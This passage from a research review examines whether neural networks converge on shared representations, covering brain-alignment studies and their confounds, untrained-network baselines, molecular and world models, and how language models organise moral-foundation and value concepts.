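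The conference version adds Granger tests, which check whether the past values of one series improve predictions of another. Past alignment predicted future performance more reliably than the reverse. This version describes alignment as an early-emerging correlate of learning, which is a fairer description. Alignment could rise early just because CKA gives more weight to the high-variance directions that networks tend to learn first, even if performance depends mostly on details they learn later.

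Interfering with alignment gives more direct evidence about its role. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) describes language models trained to predict brain activity badly while still predicting text well. These models did worse on tests of linguistic competence, especially on meaning and grammar, so brain alignment isn't an irrelevant by-product, at least for language. However, brain responses to a sentence presumably carry information about its grammar and meaning, and training a model to predict those responses badly may remove that information. The model would then do worse whether or not it had organised the information as a brain does.

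### Translation between people's brains

Comparing one person's brain with another's gives a useful standard for judging networks. In *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla tried to translate between the brain responses of the eight people in NSD without giving the translator information about which responses belonged to the same picture.

The researchers first trained a separate encoder on each person's scans. The encoder gave more weight to voxels that responded consistently, and it learned to place repeated showings of the same photograph close together and different photographs further apart. They did not give it the photographs or anyone else's scans. They then used Dar's mini-vec2vec to find a rotation from one person's embeddings to another's, using photographs that only one of the two people had seen.

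The rotation depended on the method's random starting point, so they computed ten candidates for each pair of people and kept the most consistent set. In a consistent set, for example, translating from person 1 to person 2 and then to person 3 gives nearly the same result as translating directly from person 1 to person 3. They then combined the rotations into one shared space for all eight people.

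For the test, they translated one person's response to each of 515 new photographs and looked for the other person's response to the same photograph.

| Method | Correct photograph ranked first | Average rank of correct photograph |
|---|---|---|
| No alignment | 0.7% | 189 |
| Both people's scans mapped to a vision network | 48% | 5.5 |
| Unpaired rotation | 78% | 2.7 |
| Unpaired rotations combined in a shared space | 82% | 2.1 |
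| Rotation fitted to paired examples | 88% | 1.7 |

A random guess would be right 0.2% of the time. The shared space could also predict the responses of individual voxels. When a decoder trained on one person's brain was applied to another person's translated embeddings, its predictions correlated with the recorded responses at 0.35 on average, compared with 0.43 when it used the first person's own embeddings.

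As with text embeddings, correctly matching one photograph among 515 takes little shared information, only about nine bits. The correlation between the two people's tables of distances averaged 0.63.

The encoders may also have contributed to the shared geometry. Another matching method, which compares the distances within each set, identified the correct photograph 1.1% of the time from lightly processed scans and 46.5% of the time from the encoders' embeddings. The encoders can't have created the correspondence between people, because each one learned from a single brain. But they all had the same architecture and a contrastive training objective, and Chen, Cao and colleagues' analysis of text embeddings suggests that contrastive training alone can make short distances agree. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't separated the encoders' contribution from the brains'.

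In a later comparison, *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* reports weaker results for the same method, averaged over ten random starts. Judging from its figures, there were about 900 candidate photographs. The correct photograph ranked 13th on average from person 3 to person 4, but 115th from person 2 to person 5. Both ranks are much better than chance, which would be around 450th. The results may be weaker partly because the original study selected consistent rotations and the later comparison used more candidates.

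Marcos-Manchón and colleagues also compared networks with people by using paired examples to fit maps from four networks to each person's embeddings. With a flexible linear map, the best network ranked the correct photograph first 51% of the time, but no network did so more than 29% of the time when the map had to be close to a rotation. Matching one person's embeddings to another's succeeded 82% of the time without any paired examples. Networks therefore contain much of the information in these brain embeddings, but two human brains arrange it more similarly than a network and a human brain do.

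### Networks with different goals and the same score

Even a high brain score may not show which latents a network learned. In *Vision CNNs Trained to Estimate Spatial Latents Learned Similar Ventral-Stream-Aligned Representations*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained networks on computer-generated images, each showing one object in a random position and pose. Because the software recorded the object's category, distance, position and rotation, the researchers could train otherwise identical networks to output different variables. They then used Brain-Score, a public platform, to measure how well each network predicted neural responses in four areas of the primate visual system.

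| What the network learned to report | Number of outputs | Brain score |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the object | 1 | 0.399 |
| Category of the object | 117 | 0.412 |
| All the variables together | 674 | 0.411 |
| Category, on ImageNet photographs | 1,000 | 0.430 |

A network trained only to estimate distance did about 97% as well as one trained on all the variables. Among networks trained to estimate distance, position or rotation, the more accurate ones also matched the brain better. Scientists had often taken the same link between categorisation accuracy and brain alignment to mean that this part of the visual system evolved or developed to recognise objects. Because the link holds for both kinds of task, the alignment score can't be used to tell whether it is for recognising objects or for estimating spatial variables.

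Equal scores could mean that the measure is insensitive or that the networks learned similar things. Xie and colleagues compared the networks with CKA and found that their early and middle layers were very similar. Networks with different training targets often differed no more than networks with the same target and different random starts, though the last few layers diverged.

Their explanation is that networks tend to represent how their training pictures vary, even in ways irrelevant to the task. A network trained to estimate distance from pictures of many kinds of object comes to represent the differences between those objects, although its training does not reward this. This supports the idea that the data determine much of what a network represents. But it also means that these networks keep more than the smallest latent their task requires, so their agreement is not good evidence that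 they discard the same information.

More demanding tests can separate networks with similar scores. Each region of visual cortex resembles some other regions more than others, and this pattern is very similar from person to person. *Only Brains Align with Brains* tests whether a network layer that matches a region also reproduces the region's pattern of similarity to the rest of the visual system. Even top-ranked models often failed, and models with nearly the same score for a region differed sharply on this test.

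The order of processing can also distinguish models. Using three fMRI datasets, *Convergent transformations of visual representation in brains and models* (2025) traced two pathways that were consistent across people, one that handled the structure of scenes and one that responded to social and biological content. The sequence of layers matched this organisation in vision networks but not in language models. Language models can therefore represent much of a picture's meaning, as the study of 630 models suggests, without going through the same stages as the visual system.

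### Confounds in language studies

Studies of language have an additional problem because sentences come in order. Brain signals drift slowly, so responses to neighbouring sentences are similar whatever the sentences mean. Suppose the responses to three successive sentences are 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, and they rise only because the listener is getting tired. If the first and third are in the training set, a model given only the order of the sentences can predict the second perfectly.

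Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024), showed that how sentences are split between training and test sets can reverse a study's conclusions. When they split the sentences at random, the early and late layers of the language model GPT2-XL predicted brain responses best. When they kept neighbouring sentences together, the middle layers did best. Across layers, the two sets of scores correlated at −0.93 in one experiment and −0.76 in another. Much of the apparent success with random splits came from any model's tendency to give sentences from the same passage more similar vectors than sentences from different passages.

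On this dataset, sentence length, sentence position and word vectors that mostly ignore context accounted for most of the brain activity that trained language models could predict. More complex features, such as sentence structure, added only a little.

In a broader study, *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains* (2025), Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues examined many models, methods and datasets. They found that position and word rate (how many words a person hears or reads in a given time) predicted brain responses about as well as trained language models did. These variables fully accounted for the success of untrained models, which some researchers had taken as evidence that the transformer architecture is inherently brain-like. Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge that many studies avoid these errors, and a review in *Open reviews* (2025) likewise describes the random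 assignment of sentences as a mistake in one line of research.

The number of features in a model is another possible confound. A penalty on large weights and a held-out test set prevent the crudest overfitting, but a wider layer still gives the regression more features with which to predict brain responses. Researchers can control for this by comparing the model with the same number of random features. *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026) includes this control and others, such as shifting the model's features in time, reversing the context and shuffling the word order. If a model still predicts brain responses after researchers shuffle the words, its success probably depends more on vocabulary than on sentence structure.

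Some of the alignment seems to survive such checks. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* found that correlations between language models and fMRI responses remained after the number of dimensions was reduced, so high dimensionality alone can't explain them. It also found that the correlations were specific to models trained on human language. This specificity is compatible with Feghhi and colleagues' findings, since a model has to learn from human language to have useful word vectors, even ones that ignore context.

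These timing problems are much less serious for the vision studies. Successive photographs in NSD don't form a story, so a network can't use their content to identify which ones a person saw close together. The main uncertainty there is how sensitive the scores are, not whether networks and visual cortex have anything in common.

### What ordinary stimuli leave out

Most of the brain data come from people looking at photographs, reading or listening. Shen and colleagues note that NSD, which mainly records passive viewing, offers limited insight into abstract reasoning. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues don't know whether their translation would work for higher-level cognitive tasks. The evidence is therefore stronger for things that a single picture can show, such as animals, food and people, than for things it can't, such as whether money handed from one person to another is a gift, a loan or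 a bribe.

Ordinary photographs also make it hard to tell whether networks and people discard the same information. Feather and colleagues (2023) tested whether they do with model metamers, artificial stimuli that a network represents almost the same way as a natural one. To make a metamer of a dog photograph, they started from noise and adjusted the pixels until a chosen layer's activations closely matched those for the photograph. If the network discarded only what people discard, the metamer should still look like a dog to people.

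People often found metamers matched at a late layer completely unrecognisable, including those from networks that process sound. Changes to the networks reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. Other networks often couldn't recognise the metamers either, which suggests that each network ignores some differences that people and other networks don't. The networks' scores on standard brain comparisons didn't reliably indicate how recognisable their metamers were.

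Metamers are a serious problem for the claim that networks have human concepts, but they don't refute every version of it. Metamers look nothing like the photographs in the training data, so a network and a person could still share a latent for "dog" over ordinary photographs. That would be enough for sorting holiday pictures, but much less reassuring if an AI system were searching all possible images or situations for the one that best fits its concept of a dog.

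## Shared data, architecture and training goals as explanations

Natural latents in the world, shared training data, similar architectures and similar training goals could all lead networks to form similar representations. Researchers can help separate these explanations by changing one factor at a time, and by studying networks that learn from data other than photographs and text produced by humans.

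### Why Huh and colleagues expect convergence

Huh and colleagues propose three pressures that make networks alike:

- Many tasks: every task or training example rules out some representations. Fewer representations work for a thousand tasks than for ten, so general-purpose models have fewer ways to differ.
- Capacity: if there is a best representation, a larger model is more likely to be able to express it. Two small models may settle for different approximations.
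- Simplicity: a large model could fit its data in an elaborate way that no other model shares. But deep networks tend to find simple fits, and Huh and colleagues argue that this tendency grows with size.

*Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024), a theoretical paper, also treats task diversity as the key factor. If the tasks together cover all the variables underlying the data, optimal multi-task classifiers must represent those variables. On this account, limited energy or computing power needn't prevent convergence. Huh and colleagues are less sure, because such limits may favour shortcuts in specialised systems.

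However, people choose the tasks. If two networks are trained to sort objects by shape and weight but never by colour, the pressure from tasks does not push them to represent colour in the same way. The pressure towards simplicity depends partly on the architecture, because a pattern that is simple for one architecture may be complicated for another.

Huh and colleagues also derive convergence mathematically in an idealised world. The world consists of discrete events, and each event has exactly one picture and exactly one sentence. A contrastive learner receives pairs of observations and learns to distinguish pairs that occurred close together in time from random pairs. With ideal training, its representation f satisfies

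f(xₐ) · f(x_b) = log [P(xₐ, x_b) / (P(xₐ) · P(x_b))] + constant,

where P(xₐ, x_b) is the probability that the two observations occur close together. The logarithm is their pointwise mutual information. Replacing pictures with sentences only renames the events and leaves these probabilities unchanged. A picture model and a text model would therefore learn the same table of similarities.

A comparison of colour representations comes close to this ideal. Huh and colleagues built one map of colours from how often they occur together in small photographs, and another from language models' representations of colour words. Both maps roughly matched how people perceive colours.

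The one-to-one assumption usually fails. Huh and colleagues point out that a picture can show whether an apple is red or green, which the word "apple" leaves out. Suppose red apples, green apples and leaves each make up a quarter of all events. A green apple and a leaf occur together with probability 1/8, twice the rate expected by chance, so their pointwise mutual information is 1 bit. For a red apple and a leaf, the probability is 1/32, half the chance rate, which gives −1 bit. A model trained on pictures can learn both values, but a model trained on text that uses only "apple" for both kinds learns a single value of log₂(5/4), or about 0.3 bits.

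The assumption also guarantees that the event is a natural latent, because the event determines both the picture and the sentence and can be worked out from either. The derivation therefore shows how contrastive learners would arrange their representations of such a latent, but not that real pictures and sentences have one. It also requires events to appear in the same proportions in both models' training data, but people photograph many yellow bananas without writing that bananas are yellow.

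Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their argument strictly holds only for one-to-one observations. They suggest a weaker version, in which the information two kinds of input share limits how far their representations can align. In their test, more detailed captions brought language models closer to vision models. They also mention social causes. Researchers often try to build systems that reason like people, and they favour designs that run well on available hardware, so models might converge even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

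The possible causes make different predictions:

| Main cause of similarity | What should reduce it | What it should survive |
|---|---|---|
| Natural latents in the world | Observing a different part of the world | New instruments, architectures and training goals |
| Shared data | Data from an unrelated source | New architectures |
| Shared architecture | A different type of network | New data, and perhaps a complete lack of training |
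| Shared training goals | A different goal | New data of a similar kind |

Several causes can operate at once, so the question is how much each contributes.

### Varying the data and the task

In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of image classifiers, image autoencoders and small language models. In one set of experiments, they varied the share of training examples that both networks in a pair received. In another, they varied how many image classes or types of text the two networks had in common.

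Networks trained on the same class usually see the same examples of it too. To separate these two factors, the researchers created images that combine a shape, a digit and a colour, then trained two networks on the same images while varying how much their labels overlapped. At the lowest overlap, one network learned to predict the shape and the other the digit. At the next level, each predicted two attributes, one of which they had in common. At the highest, both predicted all three.

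In nearly all the models and datasets, more overlap in either examples or tasks went with greater similarity, and increasing both together had the strongest effect. The labelled-image experiment kept the pictures constant, so shared pictures can't explain its result. But the tasks also got harder as they overlapped more, going from 8 or 10 classes at the lowest overlap to 800 at the highest. The networks may have converged partly because a harder task has fewer solutions, as Huh and colleagues would predict.

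The experiments on shared examples probably understate the influence of data. Two halves of one dataset have no pictures in common, but the same people collected them in the same way. Face-recognition networks, for instance, can be similar even if they were trained on different photographs. Large language models have both examples and collection methods in common, because developers often train them on Common Crawl (a huge collection of web pages), Wikipedia and books.

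The effect of the training goal also depends on which layers and datasets researchers compare. Xie and colleagues' networks had similar early and middle layers whether they learned to report an object's distance or its category. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) finds that the training goal influences whether models that are alike on one dataset are also alike on another. Bangachev and colleagues doubt that the models and their capacity can fully explain alignment, because a representation depends on the test input as well as the network.

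Similar experiments can test the causes of brain alignment. Huh and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Conwell and others in which training data played a large role. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025) describes a way to separate the effect of data from other causes. The researchers trained eight versions of the vision model DINOv3 from scratch. Some differed in size but learned from the same 1.7 billion images. Others had the same configuration and learned from 10 million images each, but one used everyday "human-centric" images and another used images of cells. Any difference in brain alignment between those two must come from the kind of image.

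Even the everyday images aren't a neutral sample of the world. Researchers selected them from a pool of about 17 billion that had passed an online platform's content moderation.

Comparing a vision model with a language model doesn't rule out shared data as an explanation, because caption writers see the pictures and choose what to mention. If they distinguish dogs from wolves but call every beetle a beetle, "dog" can satisfy redundancy across pictures and captions, but a beetle's species can't, however different the beetles look.

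The natural latents theorem still applies to "dog" in this case, because it concerns whatever distribution the observables have. But people helped produce that distribution. This may not matter to an engineer who wants an AI to share human concepts, but it matters much more for the claim that a mind without human data would arrive at the same concepts.

### Untrained networks

If architecture alone makes networks similar, they should be similar before training. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, tested this with 14 language models from eight families. They gave the models 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness, and compared activations at the last token of each problem. The average CKA was 0.864 for randomly initialised models and 0.612 for trained ones. Neighbour overlap was also higher without training (0.592 versus 0.435).

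Untrained networks can have similar representations because they preserve surface features of their inputs. Let X be a matrix in which each row records the words in one problem. Two untrained linear layers compute A = XR and B = XR′, where R and R′ are independent random matrices. If the layers are wide enough, R and R′ nearly preserve the dot products between rows of X, up to a constant factor. AAᵀ and BBᵀ are then both nearly proportional to XXᵀ, so the CKA between A and B is close to 1. Real transformers aren't linear, but they can still give similar vectors to problems with similar wording.

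Part of the 0.864 may also be similarity expected by chance, which is high for CKA when neurons outnumber inputs. Chance can't easily explain the higher neighbour overlap, though, so untrained models probably do have more similar representations on these problems.

A high raw similarity score isn't enough to show that two networks have learned anything in common. Comparing it with a permutation baseline doesn't solve this problem, because shuffling the inputs also breaks the match between untrained networks.

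Usama and Chang conclude that the similarity that remains after training comes from shared architecture and data statistics, not from convergence on a common model of reality. Their comparison doesn't establish this. The similarity between two untrained networks might reflect wording, while the similarity between two trained networks reflects meaning. The trained pair could then have a lower similarity score even though everything it shares is learned. A more direct test would compare a trained network with an untrained one of a different family. If architecture explains the similarity between trained networks, the mixed pair should be about as similar as the trained pair.

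Chen and Bonner's comparison with untrained networks was more informative, because it showed that training makes the shared dimensions more brain-like. Agreement between untrained networks is also less of a problem for comparisons of pictures with captions. A picture and its caption share no words or pixels, so untrained networks have much less basis for agreement, although Schnaus and colleagues still found some.

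The result also depends on the layer. Usama and Chang divided each model at the point where a linear probe could first detect whether the model would answer correctly. Trained models had an average CKA of 0.875 before this point, about the same as untrained models, and 0.274 after it. Some divergence in the late layers is unsurprising, because these layers prepare the output and the model families have different vocabularies.

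Usama and Chang also found that the models were more alike on problems that most of them failed. Average CKA was 0.897 on problems that at most four of the 14 models solved and 0.830 on problems that at least ten solved. The pattern persisted when they added two models with about 70 billion parameters. The difference was clear for science and truthfulness but negligible for common sense. It reversed for mathematics, where CKA was 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones.

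Their explanation is that models spread their attention more evenly over the words of a hard problem, so less of their processing is specific to one model. The evidence for this is only correlational. They suggest that mathematics differs because there are few correct ways to do arithmetic, so successful models must work similarly, but they came up with this explanation after seeing the results.

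If models were alike mainly because they had correctly recovered latents in the world, we'd expect them to be most alike where they succeed. Only the mathematics results clearly fit this prediction. However, a model can understand a question without knowing the answer, so the similarity on hard problems might partly reflect a shared understanding of the questions.

Usama and Chang also trained probes to detect correct answers in one model and applied them to another. The probes were right 66% of the time, barely better than the 62.9% from always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions that the probes used changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of a model's predictions, depending on the problems tested. This suggests that little of the correctness information the models share affects their answers, although a linear method could miss information encoded nonlinearly.

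### Molecules and materials

Models of molecules and materials provide a test with less human influence, because no photographer or caption writer decides how atoms interact. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang et al., 2025) compared 59 models. Some read a molecule as a string of characters, and others receive the three-dimensional positions of its atoms. The paper also included protein models and a few general language models. Its main score was a version of CKA that counts only near neighbours.

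For small molecules, string models and three-dimensional models had more similar representations than the best-matched vision and language models in earlier work. The string specifies which atoms are bonded, and because the molecules in this dataset were close to their lowest-energy shapes, the bonds largely determined where the atoms were. The two kinds of input therefore nearly met the one-to-one assumption in Huh and colleagues' derivation. For proteins, sequence models and structure models aligned nearly twice as strongly as the best-aligned pairs of string and three-dimensional models did for small molecules.

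Models that predicted the energy of materials more accurately also had representations more similar to those of the best-performing model. Small molecules showed a similar trend, except that MACE-OFF predicted their energies well but had a representation unlike those of other accurate models. It also did substantially worse than one of those models on a more varied set of molecules. This fits the idea that a narrow task allows more good representations than a broader one.

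For materials like those in the training data, the dataset influenced the models' representations more than the architecture did. Models with different architectures trained on the same dataset were more alike than models with the same architecture trained on different datasets. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that existing materials datasets don't constrain models strongly enough to unify their representations.

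The pattern reversed for large molecules unlike anything most of the models had seen. Nearly all the models predicted poorly and kept almost the same limited information, and they clustered by architecture instead of dataset. Compared with familiar materials, their representations matched less well on which inputs were close neighbours, but were more alike by measures of overall structure and shared information. As with the language models' hard problems, networks can have very similar representations of inputs that they handle badly.

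These models also have more in common than their varied inputs suggest. Many of the materials models learned from overlapping datasets, whose energies come from density functional theory, a standard approximation to quantum mechanics. The models could therefore converge on the errors of that approximation as well as on real physics. Chemists chose the structures and invented the string notation, and many of the architectures have the same physical symmetries built in. Even so, agreement among the accurate models is better evidence about the world than agreement about captions, because physics constrains these energies much more tightly than a photograph constrains its caption.

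### World models

A world model predicts how an environment will change after an action. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained world models in five simulated environments, including a maze and a rope. Each model had a fixed image encoder and a trainable predictor. The encoders included the transformers DINOv2, SigLIP and MAE and an older convolutional network, ResNet, but the predictor always had the same basic design. The paper then measured neighbour overlap between each predictor and a reference predictor that used DINOv2.

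After one pass through the training data, the predictors were usually less similar to one another than their encoders were. By the tenth pass, the predictors with transformer encoders had often become more alike again. Learning to predict the same environment seems to have created some of this similarity. The predictors hadn't simply inherited it from their encoders, since they hadn't generally become more similar to their own encoders.

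The predictor that used ResNet didn't clearly converge with the others, despite having the same environment and goal. Poor performance can't fully explain this, because in the maze the predictor reached its target 76% of the time, slightly more often than predictors that used the three larger versions of DINOv2. Architecture therefore seems to limit how far a shared goal can make networks converge.

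The researchers also joined the first half of one predictor to the second half of another. With DINOv2 first and SigLIP second, the combination succeeded in 90% of attempts in the maze and 62% in an environment with a wall. With MAE first and DINOv2 second, the figures were 74% and 2%. MAE was already a weaker planner in the wall environment, so its first half may have lacked information that the second half needed.

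These predictors learned from simulated events, not from human text as the language models did. But they shared a simulator, a training goal and a predictor design, and they used encoders already trained on large collections of images. Their similarity also didn't increase steadily with longer training. The study is good evidence that a common prediction task can make the representations in similar networks more alike, but weak evidence that very different minds would form similar representations.

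### Convergence without natural latents

Kulveit's convergent abstraction hypothesis is an attempt to explain results like these without assuming that the world alone determines which concepts a mind will learn. It draws an analogy with convergent evolution. Sharks and dolphins had very different ancestors but have similar shapes because both need to swim fast. This shape also depends on having a spine, and squid, which lack one, hunt in the same water with very different bodies. Learners may likewise converge under similar pressures while their concepts still depend on features such as architecture.

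Some of the pressures are very general. Any learner with limited memory benefits from compression, and treating an apple as one object takes much less memory than tracking its atoms. Other pressures apply only to learners that are similar to us in size, have similar senses or have access to human data. On this view, aliens would probably have arithmetic, and those living at our scale might have concepts like "container" and "obstacle", but we should expect them to share "money" only if they studied people.

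Such agreement can break down in image classifiers. A classifier and a person will both identify an apple in an ordinary photograph, but a tiny, deliberately chosen change to the pixels can make the classifier label it a toaster while the person still sees an apple. Fort and others trained classifiers on several resolutions of each image at once. Attacks on these classifiers produced changes that made sense to people, such as a dark outline added to a cloud so that its white areas looked like snow on a mountain. Convergence on human-like concepts therefore seems to depend on network design as well as on the images.

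One commenter questioned how this differs from the natural abstraction hypothesis, and argued that natural concepts need a natural way to measure similarity, since colours that form a cluster on one scale may not on another. Someone replied that information theory doesn't depend on clusters. If points come from two overlapping groups, a smooth reversible distortion can hide the groups but preserves all the information about which group each point came from. The reply is right about which latents exist, but some functions are easier for networks to learn than others, so the same distortion could change which latents they use.

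A critic with a background in physics goes further and argues that current models converge on a human-scale view of the world. Cameras record roughly the wavelengths people can see, and microphones record the frequencies people can hear. Adding satellite images and medical scans broadens the data, but people still designed the instruments and decided what to record. Physical theories for different scales don't always fit together smoothly, so a network trained on data from every scale might learn a patchwork of representations instead of a single one.

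The critic applies the same argument to temperature, the standard example of a natural latent. A gas of photons has a temperature just as a gas of molecules does, yet no single microscopic quantity corresponds to temperature in both. This isn't a serious problem for the theorem, which requires only that different parts of the same system reveal the same latent. The point about instruments matters more because the theorem assumes that both agents predict the same observables, and minds that interact with the world at different scales may not.

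In reply, a commenter described unpublished experiments with a network that learned which passages of text occur near one another. Shuffling the order of the passages removed 95% of the signal, and the same approach worked on gene-expression data. The commenter concluded that shared data can't be the whole explanation, because the order of events in the world also constrains what networks learn. The gene-expression result is more relevant, since people choose the order of passages in a text. But it shows only that the training method works in both domains, not that the networks learned the same latents.

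### How much convergence should count

Convergence supports natural latents only to the extent that convergence would be less likely under the rival explanations. The following example uses invented numbers. Before seeing any results, a researcher assigns a probability of 0.30 to natural latents being the main cause of similarity, 0.40 to shared data, and 0.30 to shared architecture and training goals. The middle columns show how likely each observation would be under each explanation.

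| Observation | Natural latents | Shared data | Shared architecture and goals | New probability of natural latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar networks trained on web data are alike | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.33 |
| Very different networks are alike despite unrelated data and goals | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.72 |
| Networks are most alike where they fail | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.15 |

Each row starts again from 0.30. For the first, the new probability is

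(0.30 × 0.9) / (0.30 × 0.9 + 0.40 × 0.8 + 0.30 × 0.8) = 0.27/0.83 ≈ 0.33.

The first observation is very likely if natural latents are the main cause, but it is weak evidence for them because the rival explanations make it almost as likely. The observation in the second row is less likely under natural latents, since very different learners might fail to find them, but it is much stronger evidence because the rival explanations make it even less likely.

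None of the experiments fully matches the second row. The small-molecule results come closest, because string models and three-dimensional models differ in inputs and architecture, and often in training data. The results for language models on hard problems and for unfamiliar large molecules partly match the third row, although both have exceptions.

If ten results of the first kind were independent under each explanation, they would multiply the odds of natural latents by (0.9/0.8)¹⁰, or about 3.2, and raise the probability from 0.30 to 0.58. But if shared web data caused the first result, it would probably cause the other nine too, so repeating the study would add very little evidence. One result of the second kind would be stronger evidence than all ten, even if the ten were independent.

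## Moral and value concepts

Most experiments on representational convergence use inputs such as photographs, captions or molecules. The natural abstraction hypothesis had a more ambitious purpose, which was to find the things people care about inside an AI's model of the world. Four claims about value concepts are easy to confuse:

1. Readable: a researcher can tell from one network's activations whether a text describes, say, something unfair.
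2. Shared: separately trained networks organise such concepts in similar ways.
3. Human-like: this organisation matches the way people judge.
4. Used: the network acts on the concept.

None of these claims implies the next. Even the fourth is weaker than it sounds, since a con artist can use the concept of trust expertly without being trustworthy. Convergence experiments are relevant to the second claim and partly to the third.

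### Six moral directions

Several studies use Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that traces moral judgement to a few distinct concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in some versions, liberty. The theory treats care, fairness and liberty as protecting individuals, and the other three as binding groups together.

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) trained a linear probe for each of the six foundations to distinguish 32 sentences about that foundation from 32 neutral sentences of similar length, structure and topic. The probes were nearly always right on new sentences, though each was tested on only 16. Linear probes can therefore detect these concepts, at least in an easy test.

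Each probe's weights form a vector that points from neutral sentences towards moral ones. If the network had only a general "this is moral" direction, the vectors for the six moral concepts would nearly coincide, with cosines close to 1. In a middle layer of the language model OLMo-2 1B, their average cosine was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six non-moral concepts (sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic).

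To see what 0.26 means, suppose each vector wᵢ combines a common direction m with a direction uᵢ of its own, where m and all the uᵢ are perpendicular and have length 1:

wᵢ = √c · m + √(1 − c) · uᵢ.

The cosine between any two of these vectors is then c, so about a quarter of each vector's squared length lies along the common direction, and the rest is specific to one foundation.

The contrast with the non-moral concepts is less impressive than it looks because the moral foundations are related to one another, whereas tense and topic have little to do with each other. Six emotions or six kinds of crime might also share a direction. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the common direction might represent emotional charge instead of morality, but did not run the control that would distinguish the two.

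The directions also depend heavily on the test sentences. When Reblitz-Richardson estimated them again in a larger model from an independent set of scenarios, the old and new directions for the same foundation had cosines of only 0.07 (authority) to 0.21 (liberty). With the same method, the directions for different foundations within the original set had an average cosine of 0.41 at a nearby layer. The choice of sentences seems to have mattered more than the choice of foundation, though noise probably explains part of this because the second set had only five scenarios per foundation. It is hard to compare "the authority direction" across networks if we can't estimate it consistently in one.

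Reblitz-Richardson found no evidence of the grouping the theory predicts. However, there are only ten ways to split six foundations into two groups of three, so even a perfect match would have had a p-value of 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Still, the predicted split never ranked higher than fourth of the ten at any layer of the 1B model.

The study covered three models, with average cosines between 0.19 and 0.29. This is weak evidence that the organisation is shared, because one laboratory, Ai2, trained all three on comparable text. But training created the common direction, which architecture alone doesn't explain. In the 1B model, the average cosine rose from 0.06 before training to 0.34 after 5,000 steps.

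### Fourteen models and human labels

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, compared a wider range of models: seven base models from the Llama, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral families, and a version of each with further training to follow instructions. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect about 200 one-sentence scenarios for each of five foundations (without liberty), and a control set of scenarios that only break social conventions.
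2. Subtract a model's average activation on the control scenarios from its average on one foundation's scenarios. The result is that foundation's direction.
3. Run the model on Reddit posts that people have labelled by foundation, and measure how far each post lies along the direction.
4. Check whether the posts with that foundation's label lie further along it than non-moral posts do.

The study bases its claim of a match with human judgement on random pairs of one labelled and one non-moral post. In all 35 combinations of a base model and a foundation, the labelled post lay further along in more than 55% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The match is real but weak, with medians across models ranging from 56% for loyalty to 61% for authority, even though Yu and colleagues chose the layer with the best separation in each case. The labels record which moral concern a post expresses,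 so a network could detect that a post is about loyalty without matching people's judgements of when disloyalty is wrong.

The comparisons between foundations are the most direct evidence here that separately trained families share moral structure. Loyalty and authority were hard to tell apart in all 14 models. Sanctity was distinct from the other foundations in 12, and fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12. The relations between foundations are thus largely the same across families, but they don't match the grouping in the theory. This mismatch doesn't show that the models differ from people, because cross-cultural studies that Yu and colleagues cite find that these relations vary between societies.

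Yu and colleagues suggest that fairness, loyalty and authority lie close together because pretraining and later training both reward compliance. A simpler possibility is that Reddit posts about loyalty resemble posts about authority. All 14 models received the same scenarios and posts, so any such resemblance would appear in every model.

The OLMo results support only part of this pattern. At the middle layer of the 1B model, loyalty and authority had the highest cosine similarity of any pair, at 0.33, though the lowest was 0.19. But the most persistent grouping across layers put sanctity with care, whereas Yu and colleagues found sanctity on its own.

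### A circle of values and the brain

Shalom Schwartz's psychological theory of human values makes more detailed predictions. It arranges values around a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones opposite. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) places 20 values at intervals of 18 degrees, so the theory predicts a similarity of cos(18° × s) for two values s steps apart. This is 0.95 for neighbours, 0 for values five steps apart and −1 for opposites. The researchers extracted a direction for each value from language models and compared the similarities between these directions with the predictions.

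The best rank correlation was 0.51, in the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, and it fell to 0.33 in the version trained to follow instructions. The result also depended on the method used to extract the directions. Methods that average the difference between contrasting answers gave correlations of 0.27 to 0.51 in the base model. Methods that search for a vector with the desired effect on the output gave only 0.03 to 0.12, although their vectors changed the model's answers about as well. A direction can therefore control behaviour without fitting into a human-like arrangement of values.

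Two models could each moderately match the circle without matching each other. If both correlate at r with the same target, the correlation between them can be as low as 2r² − 1. For r = 0.51 this minimum is −0.48, and it is positive only when r exceeds about 0.71. A moderate match with a theory of human values is therefore weak evidence that models organise those values in the same way as each other.

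Brain recordings could test human-likeness without relying on a psychological theory. Yu and colleagues cite imaging studies in which different moral concerns activate overlapping brain regions but still have distinguishable patterns. The six probe directions are similarly distinct but share a common part, although the same would probably be true of almost any family of related concepts. Yu and colleagues also cite a 2025 preprint by Karami, Zandi and Hatami whose title claims that moral representations in language models align with human neural structure. Any such comparison has to account for confounds that affect other studies of language in the brain, such as sentence length and position.

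### Models that choose alike

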